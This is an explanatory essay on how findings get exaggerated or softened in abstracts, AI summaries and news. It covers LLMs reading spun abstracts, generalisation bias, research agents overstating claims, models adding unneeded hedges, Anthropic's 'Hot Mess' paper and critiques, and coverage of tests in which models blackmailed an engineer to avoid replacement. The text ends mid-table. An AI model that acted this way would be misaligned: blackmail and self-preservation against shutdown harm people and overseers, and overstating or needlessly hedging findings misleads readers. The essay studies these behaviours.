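Readers make fewer distinctions between causal phrases than the seven-level scale that Sumner and colleagues used. In four experiments, Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, asked people to rate or rank headlines by how far one thing caused the other. People consistently separated three groups:

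- direct statements, such as "makes" or "increases"
- "can" statements, such as "can increase"
- everything weaker, including "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with"

*How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017) reports that in the first experiment, with 71 people, direct statements scored 75 or more out of 100 for causality, while "linked to" and "associated with" both scored about 50. Science education made no difference. In later experiments, readers treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable and rated them as causal as plain correlational wording, or less so.

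A press officer who changes "is associated with" to "may increase" therefore probably misleads few people, although the seven-level scale counts the change as exaggeration. Changing "may" to "can" is more misleading. When the researchers reanalysed the 2014 news stories using only the distinctions readers notice, they found exaggeration in about a fifth, compared with about 40% on the original scale. Fradera overstates the difference by giving the original figure as 81%, which was the rate only for stories that followed an exaggerated press release.

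The score of 50 for "associated with" means that readers infer a fair amount of causation from a phrase scientists use to avoid claiming it. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, tested this with invented words so that participants couldn't rely on background knowledge. When told that one thing "is associated with" a higher risk of another, 87% of participants chose "the first causes the second" over the reverse.

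That question forced them to pick a causal direction. In a further study, people could instead answer that a third factor caused both, and most still chose the causal reading when the statement mentioned a change in risk or probability. When the statement used only "associated with", 47% chose a causal reading in one direction or the other. So wording a headline to match an observational study removes the exaggeration a coder would find, but some readers will still think the study showed causation.

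Alignment results mostly come from experiments, so the more important hedges are about how often an effect occurs and how widely it applies. Adams and colleagues did not test those hedges, so it is unclear how much the missing 20% rate misled readers of the abstract by Betley and colleagues. There seems to be no randomised trial of spin in alignment results.

### Language models reading spun abstracts

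Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models the 30 pairs of abstracts from the SPIIN trial and the questions the clinicians had answered. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract had spin, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. Every model showed a larger gap than the clinicians did.

The models were not necessarily almost five times as susceptible to spin, because a reader who uses the whole scale will show a larger gap than one who stays near the middle, even if they agree about which abstract is more encouraging. GPT-4o Mini, for example, rated a test for precancerous changes of the cervix 7 from the abstract with spin and 3 from the one without. The two abstracts also reported different results. The one with spin gave a significant result for women with mildly abnormal smears, while the other gave the nonsignificant result for all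 the women, so a reader with only the spun abstract had good reason to be more optimistic.

The models could often recognise spin when asked. They classified 67% of abstracts correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But recognising spin did not by itself protect their ratings: even models that were right more than 80% of the time had larger gaps than the clinicians. Changing the instructions helped:

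| Instructions | Gap in perceived benefit, spun minus unspun |
| --- | --- |
| Rate the treatment | 3.38 |
| Rate it, given the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 |
| Rate it, given the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 |
| First decide whether there is spin, then rate it | 1.14 |

In a second test with 150 abstracts from other fields, the gap was smaller (1.99 points) and the models' own judgments did not reduce it. GPT-4o wrote the unspun versions for this test and may have removed less spin than the human editors did.

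Yun and colleagues also had the models summarise the cancer abstracts at a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone, and the gaps were 2.5, 3.6 and 4.3 points. The summaries had clearly kept the spin, but the paper does not establish whether they amplified it, and no human readers rated them. All of these models are now old, the best known from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so current ones may do better.

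### How a summary can mislead without a false statement

Phrases that limit a claim are easy to cut from a summary because the sentence still makes sense without them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives an invented example from finance. In the source, use of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter of 2025. This is summarized as "digital advisory adoption rose 12%". The figure is right, but a reader will assume it applies everywhere.

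The same can happen to the finding about insecure code. Suppose the full version is that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave misaligned answers to a specific set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. A summariser might shorten it in stages:

| Invented summary | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- |
| "GPT-4o, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions" | The rate, and that the questions were a specific set |
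| "Models fine-tuned on insecure code give misaligned answers" | Also which model, and that this was one past experiment |

The first summary follows logically from the full version, since something that happened 20% of the time did happen. The second is a generic, the linguistic term for a statement about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, point out that "children like sweets" can mean some, most or all children. Similarly, one can defend the second summary as true of some models some of the time, but many readers will take it to be true of most models most of the time. Someone checking for false statements could pass both summaries.

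Real summaries do this too. In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, a trial found that two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added the word "safe", which did not appear in the trial's conclusion.

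### How often models broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic, put a result in the present tense or recommended an action. Summaries of 100 medical abstracts show how much the models differed:

| Text | Generalised conclusions, simple request | Generalised conclusions, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
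| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20% | (none) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of an elephant and then cannot stop thinking of one, but did not test that explanation.

They also compared three of the models with the doctors who write summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*, using 100 full articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the doctors' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference by treating odds as probabilities.

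The measure is also strict. It counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which a reader might hardly notice. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes matter by showing 18 research conclusions in different wordings to 432 people and two models. Tense had a modest effect on how widely readers thought a finding applied. On a 5-point scale, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower.

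Peters and colleagues also asked people and models which wording best reports a significant result of medium size. Of the people, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, sometimes with the explanation that hedges make a message harder for non-experts to use. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did. ChatGPT's preference fits with its earlier results, though a model's stated preference may differ from what it writes when it summarises a paper.

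### Research reports by models from 2026

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested newer systems on a harder task, writing a long report from many sources. Their program extracts a report's main conclusions and searches the cited documents twice, once for evidence in favour of each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. As in the scoring of research papers by James and colleagues, a language model then acts as the judge. It gives each conclusion a score from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5, and a score of 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially stronger or broader than the sources support. These are the results for one set of 65 questions:

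| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

One common fault was what Singha Roy and colleagues call scope expansion, in which a report states a result from a particular set-up without its conditions. Another was combining several findings into a conclusion that no source had tested. Checking each citation would often miss these faults, because the sources support part of the claim.

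The rates may be too high. One of two human annotators scored a sample and gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the automatic judge had scored 3 or more. The two annotators also often disagreed with each other, giving the same score to 58% of the conclusions.

One reason for the overstatement is that the systems barely read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were typically under 600 characters long. A model that sees only abstracts has a milder version of the same problem. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate the strength of claims in journal articles. It found that claims outside the social sciences and humanities tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the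 discussion.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents, instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or both. For Sonnet 5, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 51% with the documents alone, to 44% with the instructions alone and to 25% with both. For Luna, it fell from 29% to 12% with both. Unlike the 2025 request for accuracy, these instructions helped, perhaps because they were more specific or the models were newer.

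### Models that help researchers present their work

Researchers also use models to prepare their work for the public. In *LLMs as Science Journalists*, Alshomary, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to interview scientists as a journalist would, so that the scientists learn to explain their findings. They based the training conversations on about 18,000 papers and their press releases. They kept releases that scored well for accessible language, scientific context and societal impact, and treated them as examples of good communication.

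Alshomary and colleagues did not screen the releases for exaggeration. Since exaggeration was common in the British health releases, the training material probably contained much of it. Further training rewarded questions about societal impact, which may invite scientists to go beyond their data. The interviewers were scored on the kinds of questions they asked, and those scores do not measure whether the answers became more exaggerated.

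When researchers ask a model to prepare a paper for peer review, it can understate the findings instead of exaggerating them. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that they would hold up under review. A language model then counted qualifications with no support in the paragraph, such as a statement that the results "do not by themselves establish" something.

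In paragraphs analysing results, the authors wrote 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words. GPT-4o matched that rate, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 0.08, GPT-5.5 wrote 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30. GPT-6 Astra also softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 8%.

The models also wrote paragraphs from an evidence sheet that listed a paper's methods and results, including unfavourable results, but left out the authors' interpretation. This prompt did not mention review, but GPT-6 Astra still added more unsupported qualifications than any other model. Its rate was only 0.52 per 100 words when analysing results. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the models added almost no unsupported qualifications. When they asked for scientific accuracy, most of the qualifications returned.

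Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers. They agreed that 18 changes were retractions, and both judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful, mostly because they were redundant. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong.

Both this study and the one on research reports included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Sol added six times as many unsupported qualifications as Opus when revising results, but in the research reports, about half as many of its conclusions were too strong compared with Opus. A model that hedges more may well exaggerate less, though two models are too few to establish a trade-off. Sol both added unsupported qualifications and overstated conclusions, so fixing one fault does not guarantee that the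 other is absent.

Automated review could encourage the extra caveats. Two AI reviewers scored paragraphs higher when models had revised them to address a reviewer's likely concerns than when models had polished them. When Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the unsupported qualifications, the overall score fell by 0.82 points out of 10. Four PhD students who read GPT-6 Astra's versions preferred the polished ones. They found the others harder to read and thought their authors seemed less certain, but answered every comprehension question correctly for both.

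## How did the claims of Anthropic's "Hot Mess" study change between paper and blog post?

The paper's abstract already contained the boldest claim, that advanced AI is less likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal than by behaving erratically. The claim was more vivid in the blog post and stronger in Anthropic's thread on X. The team softened the blog post after critics objected. This is only one case, but both the wording and the argument about it are public.

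*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how very capable AI systems will fail. They might consistently pursue a goal that their developers did not intend, the classic worry in AI alignment. Or they might be a "hot mess" and take actions that serve no goal. The team did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and put the paper online at the end of January 2026. A thread linking to the blog post followed on 3 February.

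### Incoherence as a share of error

Hägele and colleagues usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

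Take two invented models:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 75% |

Model B is three times as "incoherent" as model A, but it has less error of both kinds and only a fifth as much in total. Most people would call B the more reliable model.

The measure is stranger still for a single pass-or-fail test. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each software test as 1 or 0 and took the squared distance from a perfect score. If a model passes a test with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so as long as the model sometimes fails:

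Incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that passes 75% of the time is rated 75% incoherent and a worse model that passes 25% of the time is rated 25% incoherent. Across many tests, a high incoherence score means that the model tends to fail tests it would often pass on another attempt.

For multiple-choice questions, the team mainly used a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It reported similar results with two other versions, one based on squared error.

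### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on tasks that included science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. Their clearest result was that, in every setting, models were more incoherent on questions where their reasoning, the text they generate before answering, was longer.

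Harder questions usually take longer, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

However, when the team let models think for longer by raising their reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence, because it shrinks variance without changing bias. If model B averaged three answers, its variance would fall from 0.06 to 0.02 and its incoherence from 75% to 50%.

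Some of the safety questions were open-ended. Sonnet 4 answered one of these, about disconnecting the model, differently on almost every attempt. Such questions have no single right answer against which to measure bias, so the team could report only how much the answers varied. The results therefore don't show whether the failures on these questions were mostly systematic.

The results for model size were mixed:

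| Experiment | What happened to incoherence |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 models of increasing size, easy general-knowledge questions | Fell |
| The same models, hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend |
| Small models trained to imitate an optimiser | Rose with size |
| Survey about AI models, people, animals and organisations | People judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent |

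An optimiser is a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models trained to imitate an optimiser made less error overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance. In the survey, one group ranked the entities by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence.

### The wording at each stage

The team later edited the blog post, so the table takes the original wording from RobertM's (2026) critique on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which quotes parts of the post at length. The thread's wording comes from LunarCrush, a site that tracks social media posts.

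| Text | Longer reasoning | Model size | Future AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper, body | "the more incoherent they become" | "sometimes more incoherent" in one heading, "often" in another | Failures are "likely to be in inconsistent ways" |
| Paper, abstract | "the more incoherent their failures become" | Larger models are more incoherent "in several settings" | AIs are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal" |
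| Blog post, original version | Failures on difficult problems tend to be "predominantly incoherent" | Size "doesn't reliably reduce incoherence on hard problems" | The results "are evidence" that failures "may look more like industrial accidents" |
| Thread | "the more incoherent they become" | "smarter models are often more incoherent" | If AI is more likely to be a hot mess, "we should expect" failures like industrial accidents |
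| Blog post, revised version | "the more incoherent their errors become" | Size "doesn't reliably reduce error incoherence" | The results "are a piece of evidence" that failures "may look more like industrial accidents" |

The abstract's claim about longer reasoning was slightly more careful than the one in the body of the paper, because it described the failures, rather than the models, as incoherent. The abstract also stated that the effect of model size depends on the experiment, but it mentioned only the settings in which larger models were less coherent and left out that they were more coherent on easy questions.

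The abstract goes furthest beyond the study's results when it predicts that future AI will be "less likely" to pursue wrong goals consistently. That is a claim about frequency, but the study measured incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a harder task raises a model's squared bias from 0.02 to 0.04 and its variance from 0.02 to 0.16. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, but squared bias, the consistent part of the error, doubles. Erratic failures can therefore make up a larger share of errors on hard tasks even while consistent pursuit of wrong goals becomes more common.

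The prediction also depends on developers having trained the model for the right goal. In their discussion, Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would come to dominate if the training objective were badly specified. Both versions of the blog post kept a simpler form of this caveat, that the pursuit of poorly chosen goals "remains a problem".

The original blog post did not go much beyond the abstract. Its sentence about model size was, if anything, weaker, since a model that does not become more coherent does not necessarily become less coherent. The thread made a stronger claim. It called the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent", but then said that smarter models are often more incoherent. The paper also used the word "often". The posts captured by LunarCrush mention neither the easy questions nor the experiment with reasoning budgets.

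The thread also turned a cautious remark about research priorities into advice and changed its meaning. According to the abstract, the results make it relatively more important to study reward hacking (a model finding ways to score well in training without doing what its developers want) and goal misspecification (developers training for the wrong goal). The thread recommends more work on reward hacking and "goal misgeneralization", which usually means that a model learns a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. The same sentence recommends less work on preventing the relentless pursuit of "a goal the model was not trained on", which is nearly the same problem as goal misgeneralization.

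### An ordinary word with a technical meaning

RobertM objected mainly to the word "incoherent". The paper defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, but readers will take the word to mean confused or aimless, and the argument about future AI depends on something like this everyday meaning. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence is close to 100%, but that alone does not show that it cannot pursue a goal. Under the same definition, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent.

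A commenter under RobertM's post recalled a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity*, which warned AI researchers about naming something abstract they have built after a familiar feature of human minds, experimenting on it and then announcing discoveries about the familiar feature. Another commenter pointed out that varied behaviour can be the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a perfect player has to be unpredictable.

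The blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", causing a meltdown. This is incoherence within a single run, whereas the study compared separate runs. An AI that caused a meltdown every time because of the same poem would have an incoherence of zero by the study's measure. The measure would also give a high score to an AI that single-mindedly followed a different wrong plan in each run, even if every run looked coherent on its own.

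One of the paper's authors replied under the critique and largely accepted this point. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured, and listed two other kinds of coherence that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within one transcript go together. The author also conceded that parts of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and promised changes to both the post and the paper.

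This kind of overstatement is hard to catch by comparing sentences, because the results and the thread use the same word, but readers are likely to understand it differently in the thread. The automatic scoring of machine-learning papers would probably miss it too, since the paper defines its term and reports results that fit the definition.

### The dispute over size and superintelligence

RobertM accepted that the abstract's sentence about model size is "technically true" but called it selective, because in most experiments coherence stayed the same or increased as models grew. For example, the incoherence of Gemma 3, another family of open models, fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

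The critique also overstated its case at first, claiming that coherence increased with size in "almost every experiment". A commenter, David Johnston, objected that the relationship was unclear on several tasks, and RobertM called the wording "sloppy" and corrected it.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who supervised the research, wrote a longer reply defending the paper. He pointed out that incoherence rose clearly with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main figure on model size, and that results in the third were mixed. He concluded that the relationship is complex and that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, which is a narrower claim than the thread's.

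That conclusion fits the evidence, but two clear results out of three is weaker support than it sounds, because only the mixed result comes from full-scale language models. The clear results come from a survey of people's opinions and from small models that imitated an optimiser.

RobertM objected that the smaller models in the optimiser experiment failed because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein found the objection confusing, since a lack of ability could itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. But Hägele and colleagues report in the paper that smaller models eventually lost the correct path and got stuck, which reduced their variance. The smaller models were therefore less incoherent partly because they failed in a more uniform way, which few people would call misalignment.

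RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein disagreed most about superintelligence. RobertM argued that the experiments would not justify conclusions about it even if every result had pointed the same way. Sohl-Dickstein replied that AI has advanced largely because researchers found regular trends in small systems that continued in much larger ones. He expects such measurements to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

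He also replied to the example of the model with tiny bias, writing that it would be a better position to be in because any goal the model pursued without being trained for it would be inconsistent across instances and over time. He made an exception for models that developers had trained towards a harmful goal. Responding to the argument that AI companies are working hard to build systems that pursue long tasks reliably, he wrote that they are trying to reduce total error, which puts no particular pressure on how the remaining error divides between bias and variance.

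RobertM also complained that the paper "basically assumes away" deceptive schemers, models that hide a harmful aim and behave well under observation. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would count as high bias because it consistently produces an outcome nobody wanted. He is right about the definition, but the study could not detect a schemer that behaves well during the tests.

Trends in language models often continue as the models grow, which gives Sohl-Dickstein's general argument some support, but it is weaker here because the trend with size was inconsistent. Johnston, who defended the research, thought an accurate summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that highly advanced AI is more likely to fail through confusion than through scheming. He added that he makes allowances for overstatement in scientific communication. His summary seems about right, and it is a much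 weaker claim than the abstract makes.

### Does difficulty explain the link with longer reasoning?

RobertM did not criticise the result on longer reasoning and wrote that the team could have reported it honestly as it stood. Others questioned what it shows. One commenter under RobertM's post thought it trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the share of error due to mistakes must grow unless misaligned behaviour increases too. This argument assumes that ordinary mistakes are random, but a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time.

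A second critic on LessWrong, who argued more carefully, credited the team for comparing attempts at the same question, which should remove differences in difficulty between questions. But the critic proposed another explanation for the result, which is that for many questions a short chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to only one or two answers, while a long chain can lead to more.

Suppose a multiple-choice question has one option that looks right at a glance and three that take several steps to justify. Short attempts will mostly end in the obvious option, and long attempts will be spread over all four. The long attempts will look more incoherent whichever model is answering. Average accuracy could still be similar for short and long attempts if the obvious option is right for some questions and wrong for others.

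If this explanation is right, the correlation is real but reflects the questions rather than how models fail. Nobody appears to have tested the explanation, and it fits multiple-choice questions better than coding.

The experiment with reasoning budgets is also some evidence against the idea that longer reasoning causes incoherence. It was the team's only attempt to make models think for longer, and incoherence mostly fell slightly. The result is not conclusive, because a budget is an imperfect way to control length and companies do not publish how theirs work. Still, many readers will take "the longer models reason, the more incoherent they become" to mean that reasoning causes the incoherence. The medical distinction between correlation and cause applies here, unlike in the experiment with insecure code.

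The distinction also matters for Sohl-Dickstein's prediction that smarter models' errors will be more incoherent. He inferred this from the result on length and the expectation that smarter models will do longer and more complex tasks. But if incoherence depends on how hard a task is for a particular model, a long task may be routine for a smarter one. The results for Qwen3 on easy questions, where errors became more coherent as models grew, suggest this.

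### The revision and what came after it

Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper but apologised for the blog post. He wrote that the team had put the post together "much more hastily than the paper", although more people would read it. He also wrote that parts of it were sloppy and added, "This was my fault." RobertM suspected that a language model had written much of the post but offered no direct evidence.

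In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues replaced "incoherence" with "error incoherence" in many places. They also changed the headings of the four points about AI safety:

| Original heading, as quoted by RobertM | Revised heading |
| --- | --- |
| "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
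| "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |
| "Unpredictability is still dangerous" | "Limitations of our framework" |

Most of these changes bring the post closer to the data. "Long" describes what the team measured better than "complex" does. The new fourth point is that the method works only where there is a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals. But this point replaced another caveat, the warning that incoherent AI "isn't safe AI".

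The references to the nuclear plant and the French poetry remain. So does a figure caption stating that more intelligent systems are "often" more incoherent in their errors, although the finding just above it is that the relationship is inconsistent. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the ICLR 2026 conference listing still uses "incoherence" without a qualifier, though the listing may predate the revision.

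The new wording reached at least one later reader. A LessWrong post titled *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* quotes a sentence from the new fourth point and describes the errors, not the models, as becoming more incoherent. The post argues that the paper undersells its finding by treating several different failures as one.

Anthropic's overstatement would leave readers of the abstract or the thread less worried that a powerful AI might steadily work against people, the outcome that many alignment researchers fear most. Because it reassures readers, it resembles medical spin more than the alarming coverage of insecure code. One commenter under RobertM's post thought that it read like an attempt to calm fears of an AI takeover. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a message, but nothing in the exchange shows that this influenced the wording, and the alternative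 of industrial accidents is not especially comforting either.

Other writers used the same result to raise alarm. A newsletter post, *The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It*, says the paper found that smarter models fail more unpredictably "on the tasks that matter". This generalises from a noisy trend on the hardest questions. Blockchain News' *Latest Analysis* (2026) relied on the thread and took "incoherent" in its everyday sense, reporting that models lose their "ability to maintain logical consistency" as they reason for longer. It also cited unnamed "similar studies" for the claim that error rates rise by up to 25% after 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). In the paper's own comparison, longer and shorter attempts at the same question were about equally accurate.

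## What happened to the findings about Claude and blackmail on the way to the headlines?

Most news stories made clear that Claude's blackmail happened in an artificial test, but their headlines usually did not, and few stories reported how often it happened. A larger change came a year later, when Anthropic explained the behaviour in a thread on X. The company attributed it to internet text about evil AI, a cause its experiments had barely tested, and some outlets made that explanation the focus of their stories.

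### The test and its results

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. In one test, Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to email. The emails implied that Claude would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. According to the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, Anthropic found that Claude would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair.

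In June 2025 Anthropic followed this with *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. The researchers gave the models harmless goals, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and then put them in situations where they could protect the goal or themselves only by doing harm. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives the blackmail rates for five models, and iAfrica adds four more:

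| Model | Blackmail rate | Version of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Main |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | Main |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | Main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% | Adapted |
| o3 | 9% | Adapted |
| o4-mini | 1% | Adapted |

Anthropic left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because the models misread the prompts, and tested them on an adapted version instead. Their low blackmail rates are therefore not strictly comparable with the others. Still, Nolan's statement that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%, is true only of the five models she lists.

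The researchers argued that the similar behaviour of models from different companies "suggests this is not a quirk of any particular company's approach". The high rates fit that argument, but the results for o3 and o4-mini fit it less well. iAfrica mentions OpenAI's alignment methods as a possible reason for those results. In May, Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had made a simpler claim on X, which the BBC quoted: "We see blackmail across all frontier models". That would be true even of a model with a 1% blackmail rate, so readers could not learn from it how o4-mini's rate differed from Claude's.

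The researchers were open about the limits of the tests. In a passage that Nolan quotes, they wrote that "we forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer other ways out. The system card likewise reports that Claude strongly preferred ethical options, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when it had them. Anthropic described another scenario, in which models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, as "extremely contrived". The company also said that nobody had documented such behaviour in real deployments, according to Fox 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*.

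The 96% figure is thus the rate of blackmail in one contrived situation. The risk in practice also depends on how often similar situations arise, which the test cannot measure. But the artificial setting did not necessarily inflate the rate, since Fox 29 also reports that models blackmailed more often when they "believed" the situation was real.

### Six news stories

Six stories from large news organisations give some idea of which details of the findings survived in press coverage. The BBC's story and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) covered the system card. The other four appeared after the June study: Nolan's, Fox 29's, an AFP story that Fortune (2025) carried, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, a November 2025 profile of the company. This is a convenience sample with no second coder,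 so the counts are only illustrative.

In the table, a rate means a number for how often a model blackmailed someone. To count in the last column, a source must include a statement that the behaviour has appeared only in tests.

| Story | Artificial setting in headline | Artificial setting in body | Restricted options | Rate | No known real cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBC | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
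| Axios | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nolan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fox 29 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AFP, in Fortune | Yes | Yes, but late | No | No | Yes |
| CBS News | Headline on another subject | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All six stories mentioned the artificial setting, and four explained that the researchers had restricted the model's options. Only Nolan gave a rate. Two of the four later stories reported that there were no known real cases, and Nolan came close by writing that current models are "not in a position to engage in these scenarios". It would be unfair to expect this from the BBC and Axios, which wrote a month before the June study.

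The AFP story is the hardest to code. Its headline mentions "stress-testing scenarios", but its second sentence says Claude "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer", without adding that the engineer was fictional. Readers learn only in the tenth paragraph that the behaviour appears solely when researchers test models with extreme scenarios. Someone who skipped the headline and stopped after a few paragraphs would probably think Claude had threatened a real person.

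Leaving out the rate exaggerates some findings but not others. The abstract on insecure code omitted its 20%, which made the finding sound more general than it was. A story that omits Claude's 96% makes the result vaguer and perhaps milder. CBS News omitted o4-mini's 1% when it reported that almost all the popular models from other companies "also resorted to blackmail", which made the problem seem more uniform than it was.

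Some of the outlets that gave the rate reported it correctly. NDTV included the fictional setting and the two options along with the 96%. But Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, a story on the technology site Dataconomy, changed the figure to "96% of top AI models". That is impossible in a study of 16 models, since 15 of 16 is 94% and 16 of 16 is 100%.

The headlines were generally less careful than the stories. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, collected other headlines from the week the system card came out, including one in which Claude "will scheme". She worried that such coverage, and the backlash on social media, would discourage other companies from publishing their test results. She wanted both disclosure and context, but thought nobody had yet worked out how to provide them together.

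Journalists did not have to add much drama. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". This is one unnamed person's account, and a vivid test can still produce a sound result. But it suggests that part of what made the headlines striking was already in the scenario the researchers designed. The coding schemes from medicine would miss this because they compare the wording of a claim with a study and do not examine the choice of study.

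### The training that reduced the misbehaviour

In May 2026 Anthropic published two versions of an account of how it had dealt with the problem: a technical post by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), *Teaching Claude Why*, and a shorter one for the public, *Teaching Claude why*.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant with the behaviour they want. Kutasov and colleagues changed the training of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the pretrained models behind them, then tested the resulting models on honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Their main measure averaged the results from three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

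| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misalignment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22% |
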